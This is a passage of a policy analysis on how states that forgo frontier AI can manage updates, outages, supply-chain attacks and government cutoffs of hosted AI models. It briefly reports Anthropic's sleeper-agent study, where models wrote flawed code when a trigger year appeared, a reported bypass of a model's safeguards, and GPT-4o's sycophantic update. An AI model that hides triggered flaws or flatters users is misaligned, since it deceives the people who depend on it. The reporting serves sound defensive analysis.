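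Choosing between these remedies with more confidence would require better data on how quickly attackers exploit flaws and how quickly defenders patch them. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* shows patching by country, network and PHP version, and is updated hourly. Similar records for many flaws would show which countries fall behind and whether automatic updates help them catch up. But scanners usually rely on the version a server reports, which can be wrong. A fully patched server running Ubuntu 24.04 may still report the old PHP version number, 8.3.6, as sonic0002 (2026) notes in *PHP2Shell*. National response teams would therefore need to check a random sample of machines from the inside.

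Researchers would also need to know when the first reliable exploit for each flaw appeared, not just the first attempt, and how many organisations it compromised. Many victims never report break-ins, so an agreement might require participating ministries to share them confidentially. For flaws of similar severity, software makers could then decide at random whether to publish technical details immediately or after 30 days, and compare the time to a working exploit, the speed of patching and the number of confirmed break-ins. If the delay made no difference to attackers but slowed defenders, providers should stop using it.

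## Who controls updates, and what happens when one fails

Automatic updates can close a flaw before most attackers have learned to use it, but they can also spread one company's mistake to every hospital in a country within minutes. How much control a state that forgoes frontier AI has over updates depends on whether it receives outputs, hosted services or models.

| What the provider shares | Who writes an update | Who decides when it takes effect | How the recipient can undo it |
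|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | The provider or the software's maker | The recipient, unless it has turned on automatic updates | Reinstall the old version, which reopens the flaw |
| Detection signature | The provider | Often the provider, because many signatures install themselves | Delete the signature, if the machine still starts |
| Hosted service | The provider | The provider | Ask for the old version, if the provider still runs it |
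| Transferred model | The provider, or the recipient through further training | The recipient | Go back to a saved copy of the old weights |

A hosted model can get worse without any visible failure. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version agreed with users far too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after finishing the release. A ministry engineer who asked such a model whether a strange login was harmless might have got the answer he wanted. A provider can also tighten a filter overnight and block work that the ministry could do the day before.

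The ministry could test every new version on a few hundred past incidents with known answers. Testing only helps if the ministry can stay on the old version when the new one fails, so an agreement should require the provider to give notice and keep the old version running for, say, ninety days.

A ministry that trains a transferred model further becomes the author of its own updates, and can make its own mistakes.

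### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a small file to Windows computers running Falcon, its program for detecting attacks. The file contained new rules for spotting attackers who misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange messages. It installed automatically, as such files normally do.

Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can watch everything the computer does. If an ordinary program makes a serious memory error, Windows closes that program. If kernel code makes one, Windows stops the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a chain of mistakes:

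1. The definition for this type of rule listed 21 fields to compare, but the software supplied only 20 values.
2. In tests, and in the first rules of this type, the 21st field held a wildcard, which accepts anything. The software therefore never looked for the missing value.
3. One of the two new rules on 19 July required a specific match in the 21st field. CrowdStrike's checking program also expected 21 values, so it passed the file.
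4. Falcon tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20 and read memory beyond the end of the list. It had no check to prevent this, and Windows crashed.

Loading the finished file on a single test computer would probably have revealed the fault. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company relied instead on the checking program and the success of four earlier rules. It also had no staged release for these files, meaning it did not try them on a few machines first.

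Customers could run Falcon one or two versions behind the latest, and cautious ones did. But that setting didn't cover the rule files, so their machines crashed too. A restraining state could make the same mistake by negotiating control over software versions but not over the signatures.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. Computers that were off or offline throughout that time were unaffected. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows devices. The disruption was disproportionately large because many of them belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals.

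Withdrawing the file did not repair the machines that already had it. Falcon loads early when Windows starts, so many computers crashed again before they could download a correction. According to GeekWire, the fix was to start each machine in safe mode, which loads only the essentials, and delete the file. Often someone had to do this by hand, and on encrypted machines they also needed a recovery key. About 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online by 29 July.

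The insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest 500 American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines put its own losses at about $500 million. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later found signs of network disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they could observe.

CrowdStrike added the missing memory check within a week. It now releases rule files to successively larger groups of machines, called rings. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) describes further changes. Customers can set different schedules for test machines, office computers and critical systems, or pin a machine to one version of the rules. Falcon can also detect when a computer keeps crashing and automatically put it into safe mode.

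Microsoft added a tool that lets Windows download a repair when a computer repeatedly fails to start, and required security companies in its antivirus programme to release updates gradually. It is also building a way for security products to work outside the kernel. CrowdStrike has joined that effort but maintains that some attackers operate in the kernel and that defenders still need access to it.

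### An oversized file at Cloudflare

CrowdStrike's faulty rules were separate from the AI models in Falcon. Cloudflare had a failure closer to what an AI defence might suffer. It uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request to its customers' websites is to come from a bot. The model reads a file of features, the traits used for scoring, and Cloudflare replaces the file every few minutes because attackers keep changing tactics.

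Cloudflare (2025) explained that on 18 November 2025 a change to database permissions caused the query that builds this file to return many features twice. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software that carries customers' traffic had set aside memory for at most 200. The new file exceeded that limit, and the software failed.

Some customers were on an older version of that software, which kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero, the score for a bot. Websites that blocked bots would have turned away real people. A hospital's intrusion detector could fail in either of these ways, by stopping traffic or by scoring it wrongly while appearing to work. The second may take longer to notice, particularly if the detector wrongly scored everything as safe, since nobody would complain.

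Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack. Only part of the database had received the change, so the system sometimes produced good files and sometimes bad ones, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate machines, happened to go down too. Nearly three hours after the first errors, the engineers stopped distributing the bad file and restored an old one. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30, and everything worked again by 17:06. A ministry with three engineers would find it even harder to tell a broken defence from an attack, particularly if it could not see inside the provider's system.

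### Twenty states and one provider

Suppose twenty restraining states rely on one provider, whose system has a 2% chance of a serious failure each year. About once every fifty years, a failure affects all twenty states at once, which averages 0.4 states a year. Now suppose each state runs its own system, with a 5% yearly chance of serious failure, and the systems fail independently. The average rises to one state a year, but the chance that ten or more are affected in the same year is about one in 90 million (the sum of C(20, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(20−*k*) for *k* from 10 to 20).

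| Arrangement | Average number of states failing each year | How often ten or more fail in the same year |
|---|---|---|
| One shared provider (2%) | 0.4 | Once in 50 years |
| Two independent providers, ten states each (2% each) | 0.4 | Once in 25 years |
| Twenty independent systems (5% each) | 1 | Once in 90 million years |
| The same twenty systems with one shared component (0.5%) | 1.1 | Once in 200 years |

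The single provider causes fewer failures, so it would be the better choice if a failure did the same damage to a state regardless of how many others failed with it. Independent systems are better only if a shared failure does more than 2.5 times as much damage per state as an isolated one. A shared failure might be that much worse, because a country whose hospital network fails alone can borrow engineers from its neighbours and send ambulances across the border, whereas if all twenty fail at once, every ministry needs the same few specialists at the same time.

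The last row of the table matters more in practice than the 90 million years, because systems with different makers can still share a chip, a cloud company or a piece of open-source code. Even an unlikely fault in that shared component would be a far more likely cause of mass failure than any other. The Cloudflare outage made both ChatGPT and Claude unavailable to many users because both services sent their traffic through Cloudflare. A state that had bought hosted defences from OpenAI and Anthropic to have two suppliers could have lost both that morning.

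States that use the same model can also miss the same attacks. If all twenty use one model to detect intrusions, an attacker who finds a way past it in one country can use the same method in the other nineteen. These intrusions wouldn't crash anything, so they wouldn't appear in outage statistics.

### Safe releases against fast ones

If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1% of the affected machines and waited half an hour, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But the other 99% would also have gone without the new rules for that half hour. When an update blocks an attack already under way, such a delay leaves the waiting machines exposed to it. Attackers who obtain a patch from the first machines to receive it can also start studying it before the rest are updated.

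Cloudflare ran into this conflict less than three weeks after its November outage. On 5 December 2025 it was changing its filters to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, the website toolkit. Cloudflare (2025) reported that about 28% of the web traffic it handled failed for some 25 minutes. Red Hot Cyber explains that engineers had released the filter change in stages, then found that an internal testing tool could not cope with it and switched the tool off through a system that changed the whole network at once. Switching off the tool looked too minor to need a staged release. By May 2026 Cloudflare had made gradual release, health monitoring and automatic rollback the default for such changes.

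The harm from delaying an update through staged release depends on how fast the recipient would otherwise have installed it. If a patch is delayed by one day and an exploit exists a day after the first ring gets the patch, the average machine's exposure lengthens by about a quarter at a well-staffed agency that patches half of its remaining machines every three days. At a ministry that takes ninety days to patch half, it lengthens by less than 1%. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* cites Verizon figures showing a median of 43 days to fix flaws that attackers were known to exploit. Most organisations could therefore test ordinary patches for a day with little added exposure. However, a day's delay removes much of the value of a signature that would otherwise arrive in minutes.

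The number of patches makes careful testing harder. By CrowdStrike's count, Microsoft's monthly updates covered 415 flaws in August 2026 and 1,413 in October. Microsoft bundles many fixes into each update, so a hospital has fewer than 1,413 updates to install, but each one changes more code.

On 17 November 2026, an internal network that the NSA uses for classified communications went down. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, linked the outage to patching that followed October's PHP alert, after which some systems had "not come back up" as expected. A source told Matishak (*NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, 2026) that Clayton's explanation was correct. The agency was still staggering staff arrivals the next day because logins put the most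 strain on the network.

Senator Mark Warner, quoted in ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026), said AI was finding flaws so quickly that organisations had to patch them "often all at once". The NSA case is weak evidence for this, though it may be true generally, because the agency described the work as scheduled routine maintenance and the outage came 27 days after PHP released its fixes. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the other prominent outages around that time had different causes.

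Sorting flaws by urgency eases the conflict. In June 2026 CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to fix the riskiest flaws quickly and allowed them to defer others. The shortest deadline is three days, for flaws on machines reachable from the internet that attackers are already exploiting, can attack fully automatically, and can use to take control of the system. CyberScoop reports that at one large agency only 1% of flaws fell into this group, while 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet a three-day deadline. A restraining state with fewer engineers would probably do worse, but it could sort flaws the same way and save its quickest releases for the most urgent group.

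### When the update is the attack

An attacker who gets into the provider's release system can send malicious code to every recipient at once. In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service did this through SolarWinds, an American company whose software manages computer networks. About 18,000 customers installed the altered updates, which carried the company's valid digital signature. The malicious code stayed inactive for up to two weeks, so monitoring for crashes over two days of a staged release would not have caught it. Nobody reported the attack publicly until December, about nine months after the first altered updates went out.

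Slow updating did help in another case. In early 2024 someone hid a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, after spending more than two years winning its maintainer's trust. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins were taking half a second longer than they should and traced the delay to the backdoor. By then the altered version had reached the test editions of several Linux systems but few of the stable editions that hospitals and banks use.

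States can make such attacks harder by requiring two signatures. The provider would sign each update, a national laboratory would test it and sign it again, and hospital machines would install only updates with both signatures. An attacker would then have to steal two keys or fool the laboratory. The signatures would need to use post-quantum algorithms, since weaknesses like those announced in December 2026 might eventually let someone forge older signatures.

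The provider could also publish the hash of every update in a permanent public log. Each state could then check that it had received the same file as everyone else, which would make it difficult for the provider's government to secretly send one country a different version. Neither measure works well for an ordinary hosted service, because the recipient never receives a file.

Nobody can read a model's weights to check for malicious behaviour. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A laboratory that tested such a model without the trigger would have found nothing wrong. The ministry could reduce the risk by having a model from a different maker review every patch the first model writes.

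### Test rings, rollback and a second supplier

A national test ring should include machines set up like the ones it protects. One test machine is enough to catch a fault that crashes every computer, as CrowdStrike's did on affected versions of Falcon. If a fault appears on only one machine in a thousand, perhaps because of an old laboratory printer, the ring needs about 3,000 machines for a 95% chance of detecting it. Few small states could spare that many, but twenty states could contribute 150 each and share the results.

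No state will want its hospitals to be the first to receive every update, so the provider should start with its own computers. States could then take turns going next, updating office computers before hospital ones. A state that always went last would be the safest from faulty updates but the most exposed to the attacks those updates were meant to stop.

Rollback means returning to the last version that worked. Cloudflare could do this centrally, but a crashed hospital computer cannot download anything, so it needs a saved copy and a way to switch to it without help. Engineers also have to decide what happens while a defence is down. A traffic filter could let everything through and raise an alarm, which keeps patient records available but gives attackers a reason to crash the filter. That is probably still the better choice for an emergency ward. A power station's control system might do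 better to disconnect from the internet.

A second supplier limits the damage from a bad update only if its product runs on different computers from the first. Suppose each supplier has a 2% yearly chance of sending out a file that crashes machines. A hospital that installed both products on every computer would nearly double its risk of losing them all, to about 4%. If it put one product on half its computers and the other on the rest, the chance of a failure would still be about 4%, but half the machines would almost always keep working. Using two products costs more in licences and training, so a poor state could start with the computers in emergency wards and laboratories.

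### Finding the right speed

A delay is worthwhile as long as the damage it prevents exceeds the damage it allows. For each machine, that means:

(chance that testing catches a bad update) × (cost of a crash) > (chance of a break-in during the delay) × (cost of a break-in)

Suppose testing stops one update in a thousand from crashing machines, and a break-in does a hundred times as much damage as a crash. Delaying an update to test it is then worthwhile until the chance of a break-in during the delay reaches one in 100,000. That point comes after 2.4 hours if attackers break into one unprotected machine in 10,000 every day, but after a hundred days if they break into only one in ten million. These figures are invented, but they suggest that no single release speed could suit every update.

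Figures on failed updates are hard to find because companies usually publish detailed accounts only of their worst failures. An agreement could require the provider to record every update, including how many machines failed, how long the fault took to appear, and which release ring it appeared in. If a provider released ten signature files a day and one in a thousand was faulty, it would record only three or four failures a year, so several providers would need to pool their records to give researchers enough to study.

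The provider could learn more about how long to delay non-urgent updates by randomly assigning hospitals to receive each one after an hour, six hours or a day, then comparing crashes and confirmed break-ins. Hospitals would have to agree beforehand, and the provider would stop the trial whenever an attack began. Break-ins are so rare that even a trial across twenty states might take several years to show a difference, but attempts to exploit the flaw an update addresses on decoy servers would give an earlier indication. If those attempts rarely began within a day, the provider could require a day's testing by default and let each state's response team waive it in an emergency.

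## Who can cut off access

A provider wants to repair a failed update as much as its customers do. But if its government orders it to stop a service, it may not be allowed to restore that service, even if its engineers know exactly how. In June 2026 the US government gave such an order, which affected close allies within hours.

### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted defenders in Project Glasswing.

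On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model. Lutnick acted after Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees.

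Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Willison (2026) published the log of a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The replies stopped just before 7 pm in California, a little over four and a half hours after the letter arrived. Older Claude models kept working, and users saw an error message with advice to switch to one of them. DiMolfetta (2026) reported that parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5 that month, after the White House imposed limits.

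On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. The exemption applied only to Mythos 5, and the partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure.

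Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick warned that he could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

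Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a new filter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped more harmless coding and debugging. Mythos 5 came back only for the approved American organisations, while Anthropic negotiated with the government over its foreign partners.

### Who kept the older model

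The order did not name Mythos Preview, the earlier version that Glasswing's partners had been using. Cisco and Dragos, an American company that protects industrial systems, told Bloomberg they still had it. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* points out that nobody outside Anthropic knew how the company was choosing who kept access.

Reports conflict over whether the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access before the order. heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*, which summarises the same Bloomberg report, lists ENISA among the participants that lost access. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) describes both ENISA and NATO as cut off, but also describes ENISA's access as still under discussion days before the order.

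In early June, Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reported that an ENISA official had confirmed the agency had no active access, and a source told Agence Europe that the two sides were still working out terms for secure access. ENISA therefore probably lost an offer of access rather than a tool it was already using, and the reports that counted it among Glasswing's users were premature. NATO's position is less clear.

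The European Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had Mythos 5, 76 days after the American organisations regained access. ENISA already had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber in the meantime (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). But a state that had given up its own AI programme in exchange for Anthropic's invitation would have received nothing in return that summer.

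### The arguments over the order

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public defence of the order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets his account beside Anthropic's. He said a partner that both sides trusted had shown that users could turn Fable 5 into something like a cyber weapon. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and when it refused, they reluctantly used export controls as a last resort. If Sacks was right about the danger, speed was justified, because nobody can recall an exploit once an attacker has it.

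Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It warned that if every developer had to withdraw a model over such a narrow bypass, almost all new releases in the industry would stop. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models but wanted a process set out in law, with clear criteria. Amazon's report is not public, so outsiders cannot determine how serious the bypass was. According to Anthropic, government testers later agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were very strong.

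The order's breadth is harder to defend than its speed. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that officials could have told Anthropic about the bypass in confidence and set a deadline for repairs, as security researchers do with ordinary software flaws. The government would answer that it had tried asking. But the danger it described came from anyone who could use the bypass, and American criminals could use it as easily as foreign ones.

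Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, objected that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that might become unavailable overnight, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. Britain asked for an exemption, but a source close to Trump told the *Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of one.

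The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers suddenly lost tools built on Fable 5. But the model had been on sale for only three days, so few of them can have depended on it heavily. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, stressed that customers lost two models and kept the rest of the service. A similar order against a model that hospitals had used for three years would do much more damage.

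### From chips and weights to a running service

American export controls on AI began with chips, and the short-lived diffusion rule of 2025 would have extended them to model weights. These controls apply to the transfer of chips or weights, whereas a ministry that uses a hosted model receives only its outputs.

The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use cloud software remotely was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would bring such use under export law. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that legislators thought the department lacked this power, whereas Lutnick's letter assumed that the department already had it.

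He cited two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the second provision an odd basis for an order that covered every foreigner. It also doubts that using a model amounts to a "release" of its technology.

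The department's best reply may be that access could slowly give away the technology itself through distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a new model on the answers. But the rules for foreigners inside the United States already exclude compiled programs, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from them. A company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

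Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that some of a model's answers might themselves be exports, because export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items. On that reading, an alert that included a working exploit could need a licence. A published patch should not need one, because the rules generally exempt published information. American controls on hacking tools also make an exception for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to incidents, which would probably protect most private warnings. Finished patches are the hardest form of help for a government to stop by law.

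### Cutoffs without a formal order

Governments can also block access by asking developers to withhold their models. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, it gave the model only to American organisations. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had tested earlier Anthropic models before release, did not get it. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, attributes this to a White House request that emerged later that month. The White House's cyber office had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. An official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and that the policy applied to every new frontier model.

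That is a reasonable aim if the review takes days, but the British testers could not know how long it would take, and they had no order to challenge in court. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed the decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) credits lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately commented, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Few restraining states would have as much to bargain with as Britain, which has an intelligence alliance with Washington and a testing institute that American companies value.

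Sanctions can also cut off access indirectly, by making companies afraid to serve a particular person. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider.

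Microsoft disputed the way many people understood this, saying that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court and had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's "disconnection". Both sides' statements are consistent with Khan losing his account while his colleagues kept theirs, but how far Microsoft was responsible remains disputed. Later that year, without waiting to settle the point, the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

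The case shows that a state that forgoes frontier AI could face a much narrower cutoff than the one in June 2026. Sanctions on the head of its national cyber agency could make a provider close that person's account, or refuse to deal with the agency at all, without affecting access for the rest of the government.

### What still works afterwards

How much a state loses, and how soon, depends mainly on what it was receiving.

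| Form of help | The same day | A month later | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches | Installed patches still work | Public patches keep arriving, but private findings have stopped | Local software has gone a year without the provider's review |
| Signatures and alerts | Existing rules still run | Attackers have changed many of the listed addresses and files | Most rules catch only old attacks |
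| Hosted service | Scans stop, though saved results remain | Engineers rely on older tools or another supplier | Defence is as good as the replacement |
| Transferred model | The model still runs | It is almost as useful as before | Attackers probably have better models |

Losing patches causes harm slowly, since a hospital that runs Windows would keep getting Microsoft's fixes unless Microsoft were also ordered to stop. The tax office's old program would be more exposed because no one else was checking it for flaws, but the risk would grow only once an attacker found a flaw that the provider would have found first. Signatures lose value faster, although those that describe behaviour may stay useful for years.

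A hosted service fails abruptly, but the harm depends on timing. If emergencies on the scale of the PHP flaws occurred at random, averaging one a month, the chance of at least one during an 18-day cutoff would be 1 − *e*^(−18/30), or about 45%. At two a year, it would be about 9%. A ministry could get through most short cutoffs without harm, but one could still come while its engineers were halfway through tracing a break-in.

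A second supplier reduces that risk if the ministry has set it up beforehand. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised customers to list every internal tool that sent requests to the suspended models, including tools that automatically switched to the newest one. A ministry may discover only during a cutoff that its help desk and its intrusion detector used the same model. Two American suppliers would give little protection against an order that covered both.

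A transferred model lasts longest after a cutoff, provided it does not sit on sealed hardware that needs the provider's key to restart, but its advantage still fades. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind closed ones on cyber work, even a model that was the world's best at the cutoff would have free equivalents about that long afterwards. The ministry could then run one of those on the chips it already had, which would keep it defended but without a lead over what anyone can download.

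A supplier's decision to cut off access would also affect some biological defences more than others. A forecasting model on the health ministry's own server would still process clinic reports, and vaccine doses already delivered would remain usable until they expired. But if a hosted DNA screening service stopped, a DNA synthesis company would immediately have to either hold its customers' orders or ship them unscreened.

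### Chokepoints, and why Europe built Galileo

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) how some states gain the power to cut off others' access. Networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers want to join where most others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

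Their main examples included SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, which made it much harder for Iran to receive payment for its oil.

Woodward and Rogoyski apply the theory to frontier AI, where the hub is a handful of companies and their data centres. A hosted scanner gives the provider's government both powers, since it could read the code a ministry submits and cut off the service. Sharing patches leaves a weaker chokepoint, and transferring weights nearly removes it. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist. Hosted models have one in their data centres, but weights stored on servers in thirty countries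 do not. The American attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s largely failed because people could copy the code.

Farrell and Newman's theory also predicts that states will look for a way out once someone uses a chokepoint against them. Satellite navigation is a good example. The US military runs GPS and has let anyone use it for free since the 1980s. Until 2000 it deliberately degraded the civilian signal, causing errors of up to about 100 metres, and afterwards it could still deny the service to a region in a crisis. Although it never cut Europe off, European governments built their own system, Galileo, which began service in 2016. They also wanted the industrial contracts and better coverage in the far north, but independence from a foreign military was a central reason. Russia and China built systems too, and Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of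 dollars.

When Galileo failed for almost a week in July 2019, most phones and cars kept working on GPS because their receivers used both systems. Galileo's founders did not emphasise redundancy, but having two independent systems protected users better than owning either one would have.

AI differs from satellite navigation in its costs and in what the restraining state has promised. A navigation satellite works for a decade or more, whereas the cost of training a leading model has been growing by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. Europe could respond to its doubts about GPS by launching its own satellites, but a restraining state that doubted its provider would have to break its agreement to build its own frontier AI. It therefore has more reason than Europe had to insist on help that would keep working if the provider cut off access.

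### Companies, creditors and Beijing

A provider can end access without any government's involvement. Anthropic's terms prohibit use in Greater China, and heise online reports that these terms led two paying American customers, Goldman Sachs and then JPMorgan Chase, to cut off their Hong Kong staff. Companies also retire old models, change their prices and ration computing power when demand is high. In the spring of 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend Mythos to about 120 organisations, partly because it feared the new users would slow the government's own use, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. During a worldwide emergency, a foreign ministry could be among the last to get computing power.

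A company can also run out of money. Woodward and Rogoyski consider the leading AI companies fragile because their borrowing far exceeds their earnings. They expect a buyer would take over a failing one, though prices might rise and development might slow. American bankruptcy law generally lets a failed company drop a contract to provide a service, but someone who already licenses its intellectual property can usually keep using it, without a right to updates. A ministry with licensed weights would therefore probably keep its model, while one with a hosted account might get only a claim for unpaid compensation.

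Using Chinese models as well as American ones would spread the risk of losing access, but China could also impose restrictions. It could limit future releases under the export rules it proposed in October 2026, and Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that it might go further if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. China could also cut off a service hosted in Shanghai as easily as the United States could cut off one hosted in Virginia.

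### Whether June 2026 was an exception

The June order resulted from an unusual combination of a disputed bypass and a company's existing legal fight with the Pentagon, and officials withdrew it after 18 days. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that by September ENISA was testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release. The October reversal over British testing also suggests that the June order was an exception.

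Other evidence suggests a lasting change. iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model* reported that, even before the order, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey said British banks' access to Mythos seemed to be caught up in a process with the US administration. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that officials had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners they had approved. This was the first time they had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release.

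CNBC later reported that Anthropic's and OpenAI's lists of partners for their cyber models would need government approval. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, a White House official denied that the government approves releases and called participation voluntary. Outsiders cannot easily reconcile the two claims because the government's review framework is not public. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that officials resort to emergency controls and private pressure because they have no standard process.

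How officials respond to the next serious bypass of a leading model's safeguards will be the best evidence of whether they are likely to repeat the June order against all foreigners. If they give the company a private deadline and restrict only the dangerous behaviour, the June order will look like an early mistake. A second such order would be strong evidence of a pattern, especially if it applied to a different company, since that would weaken the theory that the first was partly a quarrel with Anthropic. A court ruling that remote use is not an export would make further orders harder to impose, unless Congress then passed the Remote Access Security Act.

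Governments could record, for each new model, how many days pass between the first American agency getting access and the first foreign agency getting it. The gap for ENISA was about a week with GPT-6 Astra, if American agencies got it on release day, and at least 76 days with Mythos 5 after the June exemptions. A few more releases would show which gap is normal for allies. States that forgo frontier AI and are not American allies would need a separate count, starting with the first one to receive a model.

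## Escrow and multilateral hosting as protection against a cutoff

Countries that import reactor fuel have long worried that suppliers might cut them off for political reasons. This fear gives a country a reason, or an excuse, to build its own uranium enrichment plant, which could also make material for bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore keeps a reserve of enriched uranium that no supplier's government owns. Nobody appears to have built anything similar for AI. A state that forgoes frontier AI could ask for escrow, in which a third party stores a copy of the model and must release it under agreed conditions. Or it could ask for multilateral hosting, in which several governments jointly control the service so that no single one can stop it.

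### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett towards the reserve if the IAEA could raise another $100 million, according to Rauf (2015). Japan's nuclear research agency, JAEA, lists $49 million from the United States, €24.4 million from the European Union and smaller sums from Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates, Norway and Kazakhstan. The IAEA expected the initial $150 million in pledges to cover set-up and running costs until 2036.

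The bank opened in October 2019 at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan, thirteen years after Buffett's offer. It holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, enough to fill one typical large reactor. Under the IAEA's rules, a member state can draw on it only if:

- exceptional circumstances have interrupted the fuel supply to one of its power plants;
- it cannot get the fuel on the market, from another government or by any other means;
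- it has a comprehensive inspection agreement with the IAEA;
- the latest inspection report found no diversion of declared nuclear material, and the IAEA's board is not considering any problem with inspections there.

The IAEA's director general decides whether a request meets these conditions. The state pays the full cost of replacing the uranium it takes, and may use it only to make fuel for a power reactor.

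The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reports that, according to the plant, nobody has ever requested fuel from the bank. The bank may still reassure states that never need it, as insurance does, but it is unknown how quickly it could deliver fuel in a real emergency. It is also small. Rauf calculated that it would hold enough for about three of the partial reloads reactors regularly need, while the market supplies more than 380 a year.

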